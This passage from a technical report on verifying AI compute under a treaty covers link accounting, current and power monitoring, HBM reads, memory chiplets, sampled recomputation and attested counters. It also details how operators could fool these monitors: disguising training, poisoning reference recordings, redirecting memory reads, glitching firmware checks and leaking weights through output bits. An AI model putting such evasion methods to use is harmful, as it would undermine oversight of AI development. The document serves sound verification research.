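| One number from an experiment | 4 bytes | A third of a second |
| A ten-page report | 30 KB | 40 minutes |
| The small LoRA adapter from the earlier example | 34 MB | One month |
| An 8-billion-weight model compressed to one bit per weight | 1 GB | 2.5 years |
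| The same model at 16 bits per weight | 16 GB | 41 years |
| A large model | 1 TB | 2,500 years |

The same rate is far too low for running a secret commercial service. Cankaya calculates that getting even 0.01% of the cluster's output past the verifier would take at least 160,000 bits per second, 1,600 times the estimated rate.

The estimate can be this low only if the verifier can reproduce the model's answers almost exactly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. At 100 million tokens per second, that is 10 megabits per second, 100,000 times the estimate. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This kind of accounting therefore needs exact replay, at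 least for large services.

The allowance also has to be a combined total for the whole data centre. If the verifier tolerated 100 unexplained bits per second at each of 100,000 accelerators, the total would again be 10 megabits per second.

### Preventing a computation and preventing its use

Membership limits, bandwidth caps and delays make a forbidden computation slower or impossible. Input-output accounting lets the computation run but is meant to keep anyone from benefiting from it. Whether this is enough depends on the rule's purpose.

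Monitoring the links alone is enough to enforce a rule against offering an unapproved model to the public, because customers need answers in large quantities and those answers have to leave the data centre. It is also enough to enforce a rule against exporting weights, as long as the verifier can reproduce outputs well enough that little weight data can leak through them.

A limit on the size of training runs is harder to enforce. Accounting can keep a forbidden model inside the data centre, but a state that later leaves the treaty can start using it freely the same day. Until then, the state could have the model work on problems with short answers. The verifier could reduce the danger of a state leaving with a usable model by regularly cutting the power and wiping the drives, though this would also interrupt legitimate work. A bandwidth cap or membership limit gives better protection, because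 the state would leave with a model it had barely begun to train.

Accounting also detects violations late. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier checks the hashes after the data has left. If a state is leaving the treaty, the monitor has to block traffic immediately. It can use a cap or encryption to do this, but rerunning every answer before releasing it would take about as much computing power as the original service.

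Keeping results inside the cluster is least useful for enforcing a rule against a particular line of research. A cluster might spend months searching for a better training method or a flaw in widely used software, and the finding could fit on one page, which takes only a few minutes to send at 100 bits per second. Bandwidth caps and membership limits wouldn't reliably prevent such work either, because small clusters may be enough for it. To enforce this kind of rule, the verifier needs measurements other than link traffic to show how busy the accelerators were and what they were computing.

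## Adding measurements from inside or around the package

Other measurements can fill some of the gaps in a record of PCIe and NVLink traffic. Measurements taken outside the package require little trust in the accelerator, but they are indirect. More direct measurements depend on the chip being inspected or require its manufacturer's help.

### Supply current as a check on declared work

Every operation takes energy, so an accelerator can't do heavy work without drawing current. The verifier can clamp a sensor around the supply cables and read it without going through any hardware or software that the operator controls. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a verifier can use such a sensor to check a declared workload.

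The experiment used one NVIDIA H200 and a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Training was prohibited, and Kimpson disguised it in five ways, such as alternating it with text generation or running both programs at once. The check works as follows:

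1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each one with 25 numbers, such as how much of the signal falls in each range of frequencies.
2. Fit a model to windows of declared work only. The model then scores any new window by how much it differs from them.
3. Use separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, score a new window every second, and raise an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

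The model had no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, for every disguise tested. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

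The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour of text generation, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 accelerators. The 188 episodes also all used the same disguise, alternation with inference, and Kimpson tested the other disguises only on separate recordings.

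An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. While the GPU ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm, and the operator might have an innocent explanation.

### How a bad reference recording blinds the monitor

The method depends on the recordings of declared work, which come from the operator's own machine. If the recordings leave out a type of declared work completely, the verifier soon finds out. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

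Other mistakes can go unnoticed because they cause no false alarms. In one test, Kimpson fitted the model to text generation alone but set the threshold using recordings of both text generation and idling. Idling looked so different from text generation that the threshold ended up too high to detect training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training while the verifier records. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, which is equivalent to 90 seconds of training in a 28-minute recording. The monitor then missed every window of the hardest disguised run. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test on known training wouldn't have exposed the problem.

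Kimpson recommends having the verifier witness the reference recordings, spreading them over several sessions, and testing the monitor on training that closely resembles the declared work. Several sessions are needed because a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Witnessing is hard because the verifier has to know what the GPU is running, which is the original problem, but it only has to know this for a few hours. It could cut the GPU's power first, have inspectors read the code, and use the link monitor to account for all data entering the GPU.

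A real service would also be harder to record than this one. It might run many models under changing demand, on accelerators that share a power supply, and its operator could adjust the disguise to evade the detector. Kimpson tested none of these conditions.

### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

The two earlier detection studies trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and other work.

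| Study | Measurement | Examples used | Main result | Weaker cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | External current probe, one H200 | Declared work only | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | Contaminated or incomplete reference recordings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External current probe, one H200 | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | Light fine-tuning mixed with a lot of inference |
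| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip readings, nine types of GPU | The same, plus disguised training | 98.2% accuracy | Disguises designed with a copy of the classifier |

Gargiulo and Kulp caught most of the cases they had first missed by looking for the optimiser's weight update. This step is mostly memory access with little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly. A rule that looks for this dip raised detection of the disguise that was hardest to detect to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69% on the models for which they reported the slowdown.

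A verifier would like to train a classifier once and use it everywhere. Rahman and Tajdari found that their classifier worked almost perfectly on types of GPU that weren't in its training data, as long as nobody disguised the training runs. But when Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings, one labelled all the declared prompt processing as training. The other labelled nearly all of it correctly but completely missed the hardest disguised run. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers' original accuracy.

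### A power meter for the whole data centre

Clamping a probe to every accelerator is a lot of work. An alternative is a single meter on the facility's electricity supply, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute together and then slow down to exchange gradients about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts because one slow component delays all the others, so their detector tracks it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

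In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A basic meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step hid the rhythm well. The best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. Uneven steps also make learning less efficient. In a test on a very small language model, they increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%.

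Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data with a model of a data centre, and they had no measurements of real inference to check the inference part of the model. An operator could also install batteries that smooth out the rhythm in the power draw before it reaches the meter, and might have a good excuse, because grid operators want smoother loads.

For a verifier who already monitors the links, the larger limitation is that the power rhythm comes mainly from communication. Training on a single busy A100 made its power vary by only about 0.4%. The facility meter therefore works best on runs that also produce heavy link traffic, and worst on accelerators that train alone. It would be most useful where nobody can tap NVLink, or as an independent check on the link monitor.

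### How much hidden work a power reading allows

Recognising undeclared work doesn't tell the verifier how many operations an accelerator performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation could fit under a power reading that the declared work alone might explain. The energy an accelerator uses over some period is

E = r × C + E₀

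where C is the number of operations, r the average energy per operation, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. If r were constant, a power meter would count operations. But r depends on the number format, the values multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. On an A100, r ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit multiplications of values chosen to use the most energy.

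Even if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, each operation can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An operator can do the declared work at the low end and use the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations, which take as little as 0.51 picojoules each. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the A100's time and the hidden work takes the other 58%. The A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the number of hidden operations is 116% of the number of 16-bit operations it could do over the whole period.

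The 116% is a ceiling, since perhaps no real program could reach every extreme at once. But Kimpson and colleagues built a working attack that hid 41%. The verifier can lower the ceiling with more information or stronger assumptions, each added to the ones before:

| What the verifier adds | Largest hidden computation, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format | 116% |
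| Re-running the declared work to measure its energy | 34% |
| Assuming hidden work costs as much per operation as real language-model layers | 7.1% |
| Assuming the overhead of a GPU already in use | 5.9% |

Re-running the work helps this much only if the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to confirm it. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the ceiling stays near 100%. The 34% also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the prover's in energy use. The last two steps are assumptions about what a cheater would do, and the verifier can't check them with the meter.

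Even 5.9% of an A100's capacity is about 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations a year, enough to process 36 billion tokens with the 8-billion-weight model from earlier examples. These percentages are for a single GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a whole data centre open.

A power meter is better at confirming that an accelerator is idle. When no work is declared, hidden work can go unnoticed only if its power draw fits within the 41-watt uncertainty in the overhead. By the same formula, hidden work could use up to 26% of capacity if it consisted of the operations that need the least energy, or about 5% if it needed as much energy as real language-model layers. A verifier who sees little traffic on the links and low power therefore has reasonable evidence that the accelerator did little.

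### Reading HBM through the PCIe link

Power readings don't show what is in memory. A trusted device on PCIe can ask for the contents by DMA. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging one into a spare slot, for example one of the eight that an NVL72 tray has for drives. An interposed monitor could send the requests itself. A read has four steps:

1. The driver on the CPU makes a region of the GPU's memory available and gives the device its address on the PCIe bus.
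2. The device sends a read request with an address and a length.
3. The GPU translates the address into a location in HBM and fetches the data.
4. The GPU sends the data back over PCIe.

One use is to check that the weights haven't changed since the operator loaded them. Using 1% of the link's bandwidth, the monitor could reread all 16 GB of the example model's weights every 25 seconds and compare their hash with the approved one. It could check kernel code in the same way.

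But when the monitor supplies an address, the GPU's hardware and firmware determine which part of HBM it refers to. On a GPU with 288 GB, an operator who controlled this translation could direct the monitor's reads to an untouched 16 GB copy of the approved weights while running an altered copy. Sealing the monitor next to the accelerator stops components between them from faking replies, but it doesn't prevent this redirection. Filling the spare memory with random data, as in the memory challenges described earlier, leaves less room for a second copy.

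Confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data from other devices, still blocked these reads when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They noted that NVIDIA might have to relax the restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

### A chiplet beneath the memory

The chiplet in Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* would observe memory traffic directly, without querying the GPU, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the main accelerator die. It would have an open-source design and could take snapshots of memory, record the GPU's instructions, or check random samples of the claimed computations and data transfers.

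This would recover much of what an external monitor misses. In the earlier example, a B200 read its weights up to 206,000 times in an hour, while the link carried them once. A chiplet could count those reads. It could also detect when a kernel changes the weights or a second model is in use. A model with billions of weights is too large for the small memories on the compute dies, so it can't run without producing this memory traffic.

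The number of operations would still have to be partly inferred, because one pass through the weights can serve 32 users or 64, and serving 64 takes about twice as many operations. The chiplet would have to work out the number of users from the attention caches and activations that the GPU reads along with the weights. It would not see data that stays in the compute dies' own registers and caches, including intermediate results when a kernel combines several steps.

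The chiplet would also have to be fast. Each of the 12 stacks on AMD's MI455X carries about 1.9 TB/s, roughly 30 times what a PCIe link carries in one direction. Accelerators normally spread data across all their stacks, so following a single matrix would require combining measurements from the chiplets under different stacks.

Petrie argues for this location because leading accelerators share the HBM standard, so one design could suit several makers, and because a part buried beneath the memory is hard to tamper with. Like any change inside the package, it has to wait for a new generation of chips, and it needs help from memory makers as well as accelerator makers. Petrie and Aarne note that major memory makers are already trying to add processors to HBM for efficiency, and those processors could run the checks.

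### Recomputing random samples

A monitor that can read an operation's inputs and output can check the result by repeating the calculation. Petrie and Aarne propose doing this with the guarantee processor. The developer declares each operation, for example that block C is the product of blocks A and B. For a simple model, the developer can declare the whole computation in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, the routing depends on the text, so the developer has to declare operations as they happen. The guarantee processor then picks part of an output at random, recomputes it from the inputs and compares the result with the original.

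Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor fast enough to double-check one of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors. By their count a Blackwell chip has 192, so this would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The odds work as they do for random memory queries. If the guarantee processor checks a fraction q of all results and k of them are false, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

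as long as the operator can't predict which results it will check.

| Share of results checked | 1 false result | 100 false | 1,000 false | 10,000 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 192 | 0.5% | 41% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If 1 in 192 results is checked, a single false result will probably go undetected, but the chance of catching at least one of 574 is 95%. An accelerator produces results so quickly that much lower checking rates would be enough for many purposes. Suppose it multiplies matrices in blocks of 128 by 128 outputs, each a sum of 4,096 products. A block takes about 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOPs, so an accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second finishes 3 million blocks a second. An operator who makes up 1% of them to gain time for hidden work produces 30,000 false blocks a second. Checking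 1 in 10,000 blocks would detect this within a second about 95% of the time. The checks would take only 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per second. A small processor can do that, and it would be far easier to audit than 1/192 of a Blackwell chip.

Getting the data for each check is harder than doing the arithmetic. A check needs about 2 MB of inputs, which the accelerator may overwrite almost immediately. A chiplet beneath the HBM could capture them as they pass, but a device using DMA might read the memory too late. The developer's declarations also produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators, assuming each runs 10 kernels per second and each kernel takes one kilobyte to declare. Their kernel rate looks far too low for text generation. The B200 in the earlier example passes through its model about 57 times a second, and each pass can involve hundreds of kernels.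 Since the same kernels recur in every pass, the developer could shorten the log by describing each one once.

A correct result doesn't prove that the accelerator calculated it just then. An operator could declare the same work twice and copy the first answer, so the verifier has to watch for repeated inputs. Recomputation also can't detect undeclared work, but the verifier can estimate how much was possible by subtracting the time spent on verified work from the total time available. If verified work took 95% of that time, only 5% was left for anything else.

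The verifier can also do the recomputation in a secure facility, using evidence from network taps. Cankaya suggests repeating it on several different trusted machines, so that a fault or back door in one shows up as a disagreement with the others. Recomputing in a secure facility needs no new hardware in the accelerator, but it can only check work for which the taps captured evidence.

### Counters and attestation inside the accelerator

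The accelerator already records some of what a verifier wants. Its performance counters can report FLOPs, memory access and link use, which would supply the local count that the FLOP ledger lacks. Collecting basic readings such as power, temperature and utilisation adds no overhead, but collecting detailed ones can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system called WAVE that uses a debugging tool to read counters for each kernel, with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%. A job would take 13 to 54 times as long, so a verifier could use this tool only for occasional tests.

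The readings normally reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could invent them, or replay readings from permitted work while the GPU does something else, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on. The GPU must provide readings through a path that the operator's software can't alter. It must sign them with a key in the hardware and include a fresh random value from the verifier, so that old readings can't be reused. The monitoring software must start in a verified state, so that nobody can swap in a version that labels everything as inference.

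NVIDIA could probably supply some of this through firmware, without new hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, its GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and the one that communicates with the CPU has access to everything in the GPU. New firmware could have that processor record and sign the counters. An attacker with physical access might still get around this by replacing the firmware and disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the replacement's signature. On chips without protection against such disturbances, this can make the check pass by mistake.

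Attestation shows which firmware the GPU started, and a signature shows which GPU produced a reading, but neither shows that the circuits count correctly. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually verify claims with the smallest margin of error, but they list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem. They propose scanning chips and comparing the layout with the published design, though they say how to do this is an open research problem.

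An outside power meter gives a rough check on the counters. If a counter on an A100 accurately reports 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, the GPU would draw between 170 and 320 watts by Kimpson and colleagues' figures. But a GPU performing twice as many operations could draw as little as 280 watts if the values it processed took little energy, so the meter wouldn't expose a counter that reported half the true figure. It would expose one that reported a tenth of the true figure on a busy GPU, which may be enough for a rule with a wide margin.

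The table matches each gap in the link record with the measurements that could help fill it.

| Blind spot | Measurement | What the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work while the links are quiet | Current probe on each accelerator | The probe, its seals and the reference recordings | Tested on one H200 with a small model |
| Large training runs where nobody can tap NVLink | Power meter for the data centre | The meter, and the absence of hidden batteries | Simulations only |
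| Number of operations | Power meter plus re-runs of declared work | The meter, the reported clock speed and assumptions about hidden work | Measured on A100s, with no deployable check of clock speed |
| Number of operations | Performance counters with signed readings | The GPU's circuits, firmware and keys | Counters exist, but a tamper-resistant way to read them does not |
| Contents of HBM after loading | DMA reads over PCIe | The driver, the firmware and the GPU's address translation | Supported by NVIDIA, but blocked under confidential computing as of April 2025 |
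| Memory traffic inside the package | Chiplet beneath the HBM | The makers of the chiplet, memory and package | Proposal that needs a new generation of chips |
| Whether declared results are correct | Random recomputation | The checking processor and its access to the inputs | Feasible for samples on separate trusted machines, but only proposed for a processor beside the accelerator |
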